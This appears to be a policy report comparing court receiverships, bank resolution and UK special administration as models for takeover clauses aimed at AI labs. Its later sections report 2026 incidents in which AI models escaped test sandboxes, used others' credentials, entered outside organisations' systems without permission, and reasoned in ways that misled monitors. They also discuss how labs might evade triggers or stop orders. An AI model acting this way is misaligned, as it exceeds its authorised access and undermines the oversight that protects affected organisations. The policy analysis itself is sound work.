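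Swain also set terms for returning control to the city, which she thought the prisoners' lawyers had neglected. The manager must draw up a plan within 90 days, aiming for compliance within three years. The city regains control of each part once the monitor has found substantial compliance in three successive six-month periods and the judge agrees that it will last. The manager therefore does not assess his own work. A controller at an AI lab might be tempted to declare the lab safe to finish the job, or unsafe to keep it, and a separate monitor would guard against both.

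In October 2025 Swain refused the city's request to revisit her ruling, as Queens Eagle's *Federal judge refuses city's request to review Rikers receivership order* (2025) reports. The Legal Aid Society, which represents the detainees, says that in November she rejected most of the limits the city wanted to place on the manager. On 27 January 2026 Swain (2026) selected Nicholas Deml, a former head of Vermont's prisons, for the role. She gave him and the city 21 days to report on the terms they had agreed before she formally appointed him.

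### Rikers under a manager and a monitor

Deml arrived at a promising time, as New York had a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who soon installed a reform-minded commissioner, Stanley Richards. But on 1 September Richards's chief of staff told department leaders not to share any "idea, strategy, or work" with Deml or Martin until Richards had been briefed. Staff also had to send a deputy commissioner minutes of every conversation with either team. Ryan Kost (2026), in *NYC jail reform seemed on track*, reports that Martin learned of this from an anonymous tip and complained to Swain. After a day, the department suspended the rule about minutes, and Swain warned it that the two teams' direct access to staff was "indispensable".

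Deml had the legal authority to give orders, but he depended on employees to tell him what was happening. An outside controller at an AI lab would depend on staff even more, since few people outside the company would understand its systems. A takeover clause would need to give staff a confidential way to report to the controller and protect those who used it.

Three weeks later, Martin's team wrote in the Nunez Independent Monitor's *Status Report* (2026) that the constitutional violations persisted and in some cases might have got worse. Officers were still leaving their posts and failing to secure cell doors. In his November report, which covers the first half of the year, Martin called the pace of change "glacial", a word he had also used in 2019. *Rikers detainees were routinely strip-searched in violation of policy, monitor finds* (Kost, 2026) reports that at least nine people had died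 in custody in 2026 and that Martin thought long-standing security lapses had contributed to many of the deaths.

There has been some progress. Martin credits Deml's team and Richards with better cooperation, and a consultant working for Deml produced the first reliable count of staff posts in more than a decade. The count mattered because the department couldn't reliably say where all its officers were, and in 2025 it had no current organisational chart to give the court. Deml and Martin also got the department to agree to withdraw a 2023 memo that required strip searches beyond department policy. Martin had not known about the memo until October 2026, despite his ten years of access.

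It is too early to call the takeover a failure. Deml had been in post for less than six months when the period covered by the November report ended, and Swain gave him three years. The city is also trying to close Rikers, which divides its managers' attention. The New York City Public Advocate's *At Final Board of Correction Hearing of the Year* (2026) gives the legal deadline as August 2027, but Scripps News' *Mamdani sets plan to close NYC's notorious Rikers Island jail* (2026) reports that the mayor is now aiming for 2032.

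### What the delay bought and cost

Both cases began with a settlement in which the government promised to improve, so comparing them from the date of settlement is fair.

| Stage | California (*Plata*) | New York (*Nunez*) |
|---|---|---|
| Court-approved settlement | June 2002 | October 2015 |
| Decision to appoint an outsider | June 2005 | May 2025 |
| Choice of the outsider | February 2006 | January 2026 |
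| Settlement to choice | 3 years 8 months | 10 years 3 months |
| Decision to choice | 7½ months | 8½ months |

The delay gave milder remedies a chance to work, and they may well succeed elsewhere. Institutions that improve under a monitor never reach a receivership hearing, so these two cases probably make monitoring look worse than it is. The delay also produced a record that was hard to challenge. A federal appeals court reviewing the California receivership in *Plata v. Schwarzenegger* (2010) noted that the state had left the experts' evidence "essentially uncontested" and had admitted failing to comply fully with earlier orders. A judge who had appointed a receiver in 2002 would have had much less evidence to rely on.

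At the rate Henderson accepted, 33 to 38 prisoners died needlessly in the seven and a half months between his decision and Sillen's appointment. An earlier appointment would not have saved all of them, because the receiver would have needed time to hire competent doctors. The later years of waiting in New York are particularly hard to defend, because Martin had identified the main problems long before 2024 and the city had repeatedly agreed to orders without carrying them out.

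An AI company that ignored its own safety rules for years could be a candidate for this kind of takeover if a law or settlement gave a court the power to order it. The procedure would be far too slow for an emergency like the one in OpenAI's internal tests in mid-2026.

A clause in a contract or statute could avoid part of the delay by naming the controller and listing the controller's powers in advance. Both judges spent most of a year finding a suitable person after deciding to appoint one, and Swain spent part of that time settling disputes about the manager's powers. It would be harder to avoid the years that the courts spent establishing that nothing milder would work. To do that, the clause would also have to define when milder measures have failed, for example after two missed deadlines for repairing the same serious breach.

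## Regulators that take over banks and utilities

The judges in California and New York each spent months looking for someone to put in charge. For failed American banks, the FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, already has a permanent division that closes them and sells them, often over a single weekend. Britain had no such agency ready when a large energy supplier collapsed in 2021, or when its last blast furnaces nearly shut down in 2025. Ministers had to find money in both cases and, for the steelworks, get a new law passed.

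### How the FDIC takes over a bank

The authority that licensed a bank usually decides when to close it. For a national bank, that is the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal official. OpenJurist's *12 USC 191* lets the Comptroller appoint a receiver "without prior notice or hearings". If the bank has federal deposit insurance, the receiver must be the FDIC. The bank can sue only after it has lost control, and it has 30 days to do so.

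The Comptroller normally needs one of 13 grounds listed in the Federal Deposit Insurance Act (available on govinfo, the US government's document service). Most are financial, such as the bank being unable to pay its debts or its capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) falling too low. But even a solvent bank can be taken over for wilfully violating a final cease-and-desist order, concealing its records or refusing to let examiners inspect them. These grounds would transfer quite easily to an AI statute, because it is much easier to prove that a lab has hidden test results or defied an order than that one of its models is dangerous.

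Regulators can usually see a failure coming, and the FDIC uses the time to find a buyer. According to GlobeSt's *The Devil's Triangle of Bank Failure Part 2* (2010), the process takes about 90 to 120 days, and most of the bank's employees know nothing about it. FDIC staff gather data on the bank's loans and deposits and estimate their value. They also write a plan that identifies unusual risks and, as the FDIC's Office of Inspector General explains, guides the closing. They then let approved bidders study the data in confidence. If depositors heard about this, they would probably rush to withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail before a buyer was ready.

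Officials usually close a bank on a Friday evening. They tell its directors that they have appointed the FDIC as receiver, and FDIC staff secure the premises, records and computer systems. The staff bring the accounts up to date over the weekend so that the branches can open on Monday, often under the buyer's name. Because the FDIC takes on the shareholders' powers as well as the managers', it can run the bank, collect what it is owed and sell it without a vote. The FDIC's *Resolutions Handbook* adds that American courts may not issue injunctions against the FDIC as receiver.

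In a typical sale, another bank takes on the deposits and buys some or all of the assets. If bidders are worried about bad loans, the FDIC can promise to cover a set percentage of future losses on them. *Crisis and Response* describes the FDIC's use of this method in the years after 2008. If no acceptable buyer is ready, the FDIC can move the deposits and sound assets to a bridge bank, a temporary national bank it controls. A bridge bank can operate for two years, with up to three one-year extensions. The FDIC can also pay the insured depositors and sell off the assets. It must ordinarily choose whichever method costs its insurance fund least.

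The money that the FDIC collects as receiver goes first to the costs of the receivership, then to depositors, and then to general creditors such as suppliers and bondholders. Holders of subordinated debt, who agreed in advance to be paid after other creditors, come next, and shareholders come last. (Lenders with collateral can claim the collateral separately.) Suppose the FDIC collects $850 million from a bank that owed its depositors $900 million, of which $800 million was insured, and spends $20 million on the receivership. That leaves $830 million, or about 92 cents for each dollar of deposits. The FDIC has already paid the insured depositors their full $800 million, so it takes over their claim, gets back about $738 million and loses about $62 million. The uninsured depositors get about $92 million of their $100 million, and the general creditors, subordinated debt holders and shareholders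 get nothing.

When a bank fails, a person with a claim for damages against it is normally a general creditor, who ranks behind the depositors. Under the same rules, people harmed by an AI lab's model would rank equally with other general creditors, such as the lab's landlord. Anyone writing a takeover law for AI labs would have to decide where to rank them.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The FDIC can also act as conservator, which means running a bank to preserve it instead of selling it or winding it up. The most important American conservatorship, however, involves two companies that are not banks, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders, bundle them into securities and guarantee investors against default. When house prices collapsed, their losses threatened the American mortgage market. On 6 September 2008 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA),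 made itself conservator of both, with their boards' consent. The Treasury agreed to cover their losses in return for a new class of senior shares and the right to buy almost 80% of their ordinary shares.

As conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the FHFA took over the powers of the directors, officers and shareholders, much as the FDIC does at a failed bank. But the FHFA used those powers to keep both companies in business. The old shares still exist, although their owners have no say in how the companies are run.

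Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were profitable again by 2012, but the FHFA still controls them more than 18 years after it stepped in. The law sets no deadline, and the people who could end the arrangement have reasons not to. The companies' profits have been very useful to the Treasury, and a badly handled release could push up mortgage rates. In October 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he imagined the administration would address their ownership in 2027 or 2028 (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). Pascus (2026), in *How the push to privatization fell apart at Fannie Mae*, says the effort to privatise them had collapsed by mid-November, and links this to President Trump and Bill Pulte, Trump's choice to run the FHFA.

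The government uses its control in practice. National Mortgage News' *Trump administration dismisses a dozen officials from Fannie Mae* (2026) reports that all of the departures were involuntary and that increasingly capable AI had made some of the jobs unnecessary.

A bank receivership more or less ends by itself once the receiver has sold everything, but a conservator has to decide to leave. A government acting as conservator of a profitable AI lab might find leaving even harder than the US government has with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, because it would be giving up the use of the models as well as the income.

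### Living wills

A large bank is so complicated that a controller who takes over on a Friday might not be able to work out by Monday which parts must stay open. After the 2008 crisis, Congress therefore required the largest banks to write resolution plans, or "living wills", explaining how they could fail in an orderly way. The Federal Reserve (2025) published the public sections of plans from the eight largest and most complex American banking groups and 56 foreign ones, all due by 1 July 2025.

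Each plan has to explain how the group would go through ordinary bankruptcy after severe losses without endangering the financial system. The bank lists its legal entities and main businesses, and identifies the operations that the economy depends on. It also describes the computer systems, staff and contracts that support those operations, and estimates how much cash and capital the bankruptcy would need. Much of this would be useful at an AI lab too. A controller would want to know which customers' systems would become unsafe if a model went offline. The lab's engineers could work that out before a crisis far better than an outsider could during one.

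The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review banks' resolution plans together. If both decide that a plan is not credible and the bank does not fix it, they can require more capital or restrict the bank's growth, and eventually order it to sell businesses. In December 2016 they barred Wells Fargo from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank companies until it fixed its plan.

The main recent complaint from the Federal Reserve and the FDIC was about derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. A big bank holds a huge number of them, and closing them out takes time and cash. The agencies found weaknesses in how four banks, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, dealt with this in their 2023 plans. The Federal Reserve (2026) announced in May that the banks had fixed these weaknesses and that neither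 agency had found shortcomings or deficiencies in the 2025 plans.

That clean result is hard to interpret because the reviewers had also become less demanding. Moore & Van Allen's *A Lighter Supervisory Touch but Not a Lower Bar* observes that the agencies stopped telling banks how to refine their capabilities and told them to examine those capabilities critically themselves. Comptroller Jonathan Gould, a member of the FDIC's board, regularly criticizes the present system. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish 'living will' feedback* (2026) reports that he abstained from the vote to release the feedback letters because he believed there were problems.

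The FDIC has a separate rule that requires plans for large insured banks, as opposed to the groups that own them. It used to make banks build these plans around a bridge bank, but it waived that requirement in April 2025 (Compliance Alliance). It now concentrates on the information it would need to sell a bank over a weekend, or to run it briefly while looking for a buyer (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). This seems sensible, because an accurate list of accounts, systems and key employees is more useful to a controller than a long document about an imagined bankruptcy.

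### Bulb Energy

Britain has a procedure called special administration for companies that provide essential services, including energy suppliers and water companies such as Thames Water. An ordinary administrator works mainly for the creditors, but a special administrator must also keep the service running.

Bulb, which supplied gas and electricity to about 1.5 million customers, was the first energy supplier to enter special administration. The National Audit Office's *The energy supplier market* records that the wholesale price of gas rose nearly six-fold between February and December 2021. A government cap limited what suppliers could charge households, and dozens of suppliers failed. Ofgem, the energy regulator, normally handles a failure by appointing a "supplier of last resort", another company that takes on the customers almost immediately. Bulb had too many customers for any rival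 to absorb while suppliers were losing money on each one.

The law allows a minister, or Ofgem with the minister's consent, to ask a court for a special administration order if an energy supplier cannot pay its debts or is likely to become unable to. Bulb announced in November 2021 that it could not continue trading, and entered special administration on the 24th. The administrators, from the advisory firm Teneo, had to keep supplying Bulb's customers at the lowest cost they reasonably could until they had rescued the company or transferred its business. According to the National Audit Office, the government's objectives included protecting those customers and keeping costs down for consumers.

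The administrators could do this only with public money, because Bulb was selling energy for less than it cost. In December 2022, after 13 months, the customers moved to a new ring-fenced company belonging to Octopus Energy, a competitor. The government also helped Octopus buy energy for them in advance, on condition that Octopus repaid the money. By the end of January 2023 taxpayers had put in £3.02 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023). The government expected the final cost to taxpayers to be zero, but only because it could add any shortfall to energy bills.

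The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, had once expected the Bulb rescue to cost about £6.5 billion, but later estimates were far lower. *Octopus Energy to Repay £3bn Taxpayer Support for Bulb Rescue* gives an expected net cost of about £6.1 million. It quotes a letter in which the energy department's top official told MPs that the government would recover more than 99% of what it was owed, but that the final figure would not be known until the administration ended in 2025. Octopus made its last payment on 30 September 2024. *UK Government nets £1.5bn profit from Octopus-Bulb deal, closing the bailout chapter* presents the outcome as a £1.5 billion profit, but that figure apparently leaves out the £1.5 billion cost of the administration itself.

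Special administration worked for Bulb, since its customers kept their supply and the public got nearly all its money back. Luck also helped, because wholesale prices fell and neither Teneo nor the government controlled them. The BBC's *Octopus to repay £3bn to taxpayers for Bulb rescue* attributes the fall in the expected bill to those lower prices. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for Parliament, noted that the administration would continue after the sale until Octopus had repaid the money and the administrators had settled Bulb's remaining debts.

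### The Scunthorpe blast furnaces

At Scunthorpe the government started with no suitable procedure. British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, said the company was losing £700,000 a day, and in March 2025 it turned down a £500 million government grant towards cleaner furnaces. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026) reports that on 28 March officials advised ministers to let the company close the blast furnaces. The officials had no budget or legal power to step in and saw no affordable way to keep steelmaking going there.

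Three days later they learned of cancelled orders and diverted cargoes of raw materials. A blast furnace cools down when it runs out of materials, and restarting it is difficult and expensive, so the government had only days to act. It offered to buy the materials itself, but could not reach an agreement with Jingye. Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act on Saturday 12 April. There was no time to assess whether the plan was feasible or good value, so the business secretary gave his department a formal written direction to go ahead anyway.

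The Act, as the UK Parliament passed it, works in two stages. First, the minister can give directions to a steel firm that has stopped using some of its plant in England, or might stop, if the minister considers the plant's continued use to be in the public interest. The directions can cover whom to employ, whom to pay and how to exercise a particular management function, and they can forbid the firm to start insolvency proceedings. Disobeying a direction without a reasonable excuse can lead to two years in prison. Second, if the firm has disobeyed or might, the minister can step in. The law then treats the minister's actions as the firm's own, and the minister can recover the expenses from the firm or from other companies in its group.

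Officials and advisers from the accountancy firm EY were on the site that evening. The government barred Jingye's representatives from the premises and blocked their access to the company's accounts. Two days later British Steel announced an interim chief executive and a chief commercial officer. The first new raw materials reached the port on 15 April, but on 25 April the plant was still within a day of reaching its minimum stock of iron ore pellets. The next ship arrived on 30 April.

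After that, the government directed the firm mostly through written instructions. It had issued 17 by the end of January 2026, on matters such as the furnaces, safety and staffing, while British Steel's new managers ran the plant from day to day. EY gave advice but did not make management decisions. This arrangement kept the furnaces going. Stocks recovered, and the permanent workforce grew from 3,683 to 4,052. But production fell short of its weekly target almost every week, partly because the equipment was old. Safety was also poor. By 29 May 2025 the company had recorded 9.83 incidents per million hours worked that year, against a world industry average of 5.54, and the auditors saw no clear improvement in the reported rates afterwards.

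The government saved the furnaces in a day but had no plan for giving them back. The minister for industry said that the government would repeal the Act as quickly as possible. Officials aimed to settle British Steel's future by the end of July 2025 but missed that date. Meanwhile, they were paying for raw materials and wages at a loss-making plant. The money counted as a loan with no interest rate or repayment schedule, and the auditors doubted that British Steel could ever repay it. The government had provided £555 million by 18 June 2026, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *As British Steel costs top half a billion pounds, PAC asks govt* (2026). The committee welcomed the rescue but complained that ministers still had no credible plan for making the company sustainable and could not give even a rough estimate of the final cost.

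By then the government owned the company. Ministers had nationalised it in July under a second law, the Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026, which allows them to transfer a steel firm's shares or property into public ownership, as Morning Star's *British Steel nationalisation leads to unions calls to bring down energy prices* (2026) explains. Jingye, which says it invested more than £1.2 billion, according to ABC News, wants full compensation. Global Times' *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026) reports that Jingye accused the government of offering "virtually zero" and has begun consultations under an investment treaty. Debts are also in dispute. *Government urged to refuse £1bn British Steel payout to Chinese companies* (Alencar, 2026) reports that British Steel owed Chinese companies just under £1 billion shortly before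 nationalisation.

The 2025 Act allows ministers to create a compensation scheme but does not oblige them to. An AI company's investors would probably want a firmer promise of compensation before they accepted a takeover clause, and a foreign investor might be able to rely on a treaty regardless of what the clause said.

### Why banks change hands faster

The four takeovers differ most in how they end.

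| | Failed US bank | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Bulb | British Steel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Any of 13 grounds, from insolvency to refusing inspection | Similar grounds; both boards consented | Actual or likely inability to pay debts | Plant at risk of falling out of use, then actual or feared disobedience |
| **Holder of the right** | Usually the authority that licensed the bank | The FHFA, which appointed itself | Minister, or Ofgem with the minister's consent, by applying to a court | Business secretary |
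| **Controller's powers** | All powers of managers and shareholders | All powers of managers and shareholders | Run or sell the company, with a duty to keep energy flowing | Anything the firm could do to keep the plant in safe use |
| **Challenge** | Lawsuit within 30 days for a national bank | Lawsuit within 30 days | Court hearing on the order | No special procedure, only general law |
| **Handback** | Sale or winding up | None after 18 years | Customers sold to Octopus after 13 months | None; nationalised after 15 months |

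A government can start a takeover quickly without much preparation. At Scunthorpe, officials arrived at the plant only 12 days after the first news of the cancelled orders. Finishing a takeover quickly is much harder, but the FDIC has several advantages that it built up long before any particular bank got into trouble.

The FDIC's staff have closed hundreds of banks since 2008 and know the routine. Before the takeover of British Steel at Scunthorpe, the British business department had about 20 people working on steel, and it had to borrow others from across government and hire EY. The FDIC also has standard contracts for selling a bank, and in December 2025 it published eleven sample documents so that bidders would know what to expect (*FDIC posts sample docs to provide clarity into marketing, sale process*, ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Its money comes from a fund that insured banks pay into,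 whereas the Treasury had to approve every transfer to British Steel separately, and each payment took about three working days.

Above all, the FDIC can usually find a buyer. Thousands of American banks do much the same business as the failed one, and one of them will generally take on its customers at the right price. Buyers are harder to find for bigger banks. Three of the largest bank failures in American history, including Silicon Valley Bank's, came in spring 2023, faster than the FDIC had anticipated. The FDIC sold all three banks, with some help from an emergency exception to its usual cost rule, but the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2025) concluded that better preparation would make such takeovers more efficient and put less strain on staff. FDIC chairman Travis Hill has said that the agency's rules on who may bid are "too restrictive"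 for large failures.

A frontier AI lab would be more like the largest banks in that buyers would be hard to find. Congress could create an agency with trained staff and a fund, but it could not so easily provide buyers. Only a handful of companies know how to run the most capable models, and they compete with one another. A controller who took over a lab because its models were dangerous might not want to hand them to a rival.

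## What sets off a takeover

The FDIC's trained staff and standing fund would achieve little if nobody knew when to use them. Triggers determine when an authority intervenes. They differ in how much choice they leave the authority, whether they respond before or after harm occurs, and what they measure.

An automatic trigger requires the authority to act once a measurement crosses a set line, while a discretionary trigger lets it act if it thinks the facts justify it. An automatic trigger makes an unpleasant decision harder to put off, but the decision can be no better than the measurement. With discretion, the authority can respond better to surprises, though it can also delay for years, as happened at Rikers Island.

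A leading trigger allows a takeover when there are signs of danger, while a lagging trigger allows one only after harm has happened. The British power to appoint a governor at a private prison covers both, because the minister can act when the director has lost control of the prison or is likely to lose it. Leading triggers leave more time to prevent harm but produce more false alarms.

A takeover trigger can apply to a firm, a model, a training run or an incident. Bank triggers apply to the firm because capital belongs to the bank as a whole. Most AI safety thresholds apply to a model, so a clause that relied on one would remove a company's managers because of a fact about one of its products. That may be reasonable if the fact shows the managers have failed. But often it would be enough to stop a training run or block access to a model.

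### Prompt corrective action

American banking law has the best-developed automatic trigger. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent lenders stay open while their losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with a rule called prompt corrective action, now part of Title 12 of the U.S. Code (*Banks and Banking*). It sorts banks into five bands by capital, with heavier consequences for banks in lower bands.

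The table uses the leverage ratio, a bank's core capital divided by its average total assets. Regulators also apply ratios that give riskier assets more weight, and a bank that falls short on any of them drops into the lower band. The FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2024) gives a separate test for the bottom band based on tangible equity, which is core capital plus some preferred shares.

| Band | Capital | Main consequences |
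|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | Leverage ratio of 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital; limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Stronger measures, such as a forced share sale or new directors |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | A receiver or conservator within 90 days, with limited exceptions |

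A bank with $10 billion of assets reaches the lowest capital band when its tangible equity falls to $200 million. The threshold is above zero so that regulators can act while the bank still has some equity left.

The 90-day deadline leaves some room for judgment. The regulator can choose another course if the FDIC agrees and the regulator documents why it would work better, but it must justify that choice again after another 90 days. Regulators can also treat an unsafely run bank as if it were one band lower, though they cannot move it into the bottom band this way. They therefore have discretion in the upper bands but are nearly compelled to act in the bottom one.

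### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank was in the top band when it failed. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Accounting rules let it leave most of those losses out of its regulatory capital. On Wednesday 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise money. Most of its deposits were too large for insurance to cover in full, and customers withdrew more than $40 billion on Thursday. They had asked for about $100 billion more by Friday, when regulators closed the bank. The 90-day deadline was too long to help with a collapse that took two days, and the bank's capital ratios had never fallen far enough to trigger it.

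Supervisors knew about some of the bank's problems before it failed. The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own supervision and blamed the bank's board and managers first, for failing to manage their risks. It also found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was, and had not done enough to make sure the bank quickly fixed the problems they did find. The bank had 31 unresolved safety warnings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. According to KQED, the review also blamed a 2019 decision to exempt all but the biggest banks from strict scrutiny, and a culture of less assertive supervision.

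So the automatic trigger depended on a number that lagged behind events, while supervisors had discretion over how to respond to the better warnings. A rule that tied consequences to overdue repairs might have forced them to act sooner. But according to Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), the review concluded that tougher requirements would probably have made the bank more resilient but might not have prevented its failure.

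### Capability thresholds

An AI lab's closest equivalent to a bank's capital ratio is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the lab promises extra precautions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an independent AI evaluation organisation, found such thresholds in nine of twelve companies' policies and conditions for halting development in eight. A step-in clause could trigger a takeover if a model crosses a threshold and the promised safeguard is missing.

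The lab would usually know first that a trigger had been met, because it runs the tests. Outsiders might have to wait until it published the results, and might then disagree about what they meant. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of such independence. If a takeover had depended on whether the safeguards applied, both sides would have had a serious case to argue in court.

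Other frameworks are not much more precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". The scores measure what companies put in writing, and a company may behave better than its document requires, but a takeover clause has to rely on the document.

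Some of this vagueness reflects real uncertainty. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out one threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". One way to meet the current version of that threshold is numerical, with models replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, but Anthropic still decides whether a model meets it.

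A lab could get around a threshold by testing a model half-heartedly, reading the wording narrowly or changing the wording. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) since September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the February 2026 rewrite dropped a commitment to pause if the company could not put the required precautions in place in time. Anthropic argues that pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in the lead. That may be right, but a trigger that the company can rewrite does not bind it. A step-in clause would need to specify which version of the framework applies and let someone other than the lab choose the tests.

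A threshold can still prompt a lab to act early. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability, the top level in its framework, in an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Waiting for that confirmation would have delayed the pause by 25 days. Failure to rule out a capability is therefore a much better trigger than proof of it, at least for a response as mild as a pause.

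### Failed audits and late reports

Basing a trigger on an outside audit would make it less dependent on the lab's judgment. The auditor would know the result first, usually weeks or months after the events it examined. The lab could still influence the result by choosing the auditor and deciding what it may look at.

The review of the OpenAI models' break-out into Hugging Face's systems shows how much an audit's terms matter. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local reports 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out May, when OpenAI first saw signs of trouble. Mission Local also reports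 that the investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Their 91-page report explains a lot about the models, but OpenAI could not have failed an audit on those terms. Anthropic later gave METR wider access to review Anthropic's own incidents, for an initial term of eight weeks.

A late or false incident report looks easier to prove, because the proof depends on dates and facts. California's SB 53 normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. But KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. A state official told legislators in August that the Hugging Face break-out "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI, which voluntarily disclosed its part in the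 break-out, now wants the law strengthened, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Even with a broader definition, a lab could delay a report by being slow to discover a problem, because the 15 days run from discovery. A lab that keeps poor logs will also discover fewer problems. It would be better to start the 15 days when any employee or monitoring system first records the relevant facts, whether or not a senior manager understands them.

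### Loss of control, stolen weights and defied orders

A clause about loss of control has to define it by something observable. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic at first judged them closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' aims, because the models had been told they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and behaved recklessly. If the trigger had required proof of bad motives, the party stepping in would have had to wait for that later conclusion. A trigger based on whether a model entered a system without the owner's permission would be quicker to apply.

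Someone outside the lab may discover such an entry first. Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed theirs. A model's written reasoning can also mislead the lab's monitors. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the old records, one would have missed the most worrying case because it concluded from the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. The lab can avoid this trigger by describing an entry as an accident of the test set-up, which several of these entries partly were.

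Theft of model weights is serious enough to justify urgent action, but it is hard to detect because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. The lab's security staff might notice a suspicious transfer within hours, an intelligence agency might find the copy months later, or nobody might notice. SB 53 makes theft of weights reportable only if it leads to death or injury, which is far too late for a controller to do much. Even a quick takeover could not retrieve the copy and could only protect what remained, so repeated failure of an independent security test would be a more useful trigger than theft. The lab would then have an incentive to prepare for the test, but this is harmless as long as it doesn't know exactly what the testers will try.

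A takeover is easiest to justify when a lab defies a stop order, because its managers have already refused a milder remedy. Similarly, regulators can seize a solvent bank for violating a final cease-and-desist order. The authority that issued the stop order would be watching for breaches, but it would need access to the lab's computing records to find them. A lab might try to evade the order by renaming a model, training a close copy or moving the work to another company's machines.

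Proving a breach is easier than proving defiance. OpenAI's technical report on the break-out records that by 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models responsible. On 29 July they found another, little-used version still running. OpenAI had been trying to stop the models, and an automatic trigger would have treated its mistake as defiance. The clause should therefore require either intent or failure to correct the breach promptly after notice.

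### The incidents of summer 2026

Between July and September 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of incidents in which models entered outside systems during tests. The dates below show how long people took to notice them.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
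| Claude models at three organisations | From April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, August | September |
| OpenAI and Anthropic models in a UK government test | From 25 July | UK AI Security Institute, 28 July | 4 August |
| OpenAI models in a test by the firm Irregular | Not disclosed | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August |

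Meta disclosed a similar case in early August (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). Outside testers had set up several of these evaluations, including those in all four of Anthropic's cases. A trigger attached to the lab could therefore punish it for a contractor's mistake, though the lab chose the contractor and supplied a model without its usual safeguards.

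OpenAI had several chances to stop its models before the July break-in at Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the first unauthorised internet access to 26 May, and an internal team saw some of it around then. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test in progress, but the on-call team advised that stopping it was unnecessary. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July after an outage, made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, four days before the models broke into Hugging Face.

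A loss-of-control trigger covering any unauthorised internet access would have fired in late May if the team that saw the access had to tell someone outside the company. A narrower trigger, covering only entry into another organisation's systems, could also have fired in May if someone noticed the entry and reported it. OpenAI's technical report records that on 26 May agents used other people's credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, and Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website the same month. For the July break-in, the narrower trigger would have fired a week after the break-in ended, on 20 July, when OpenAI identified its own models as the likely cause.

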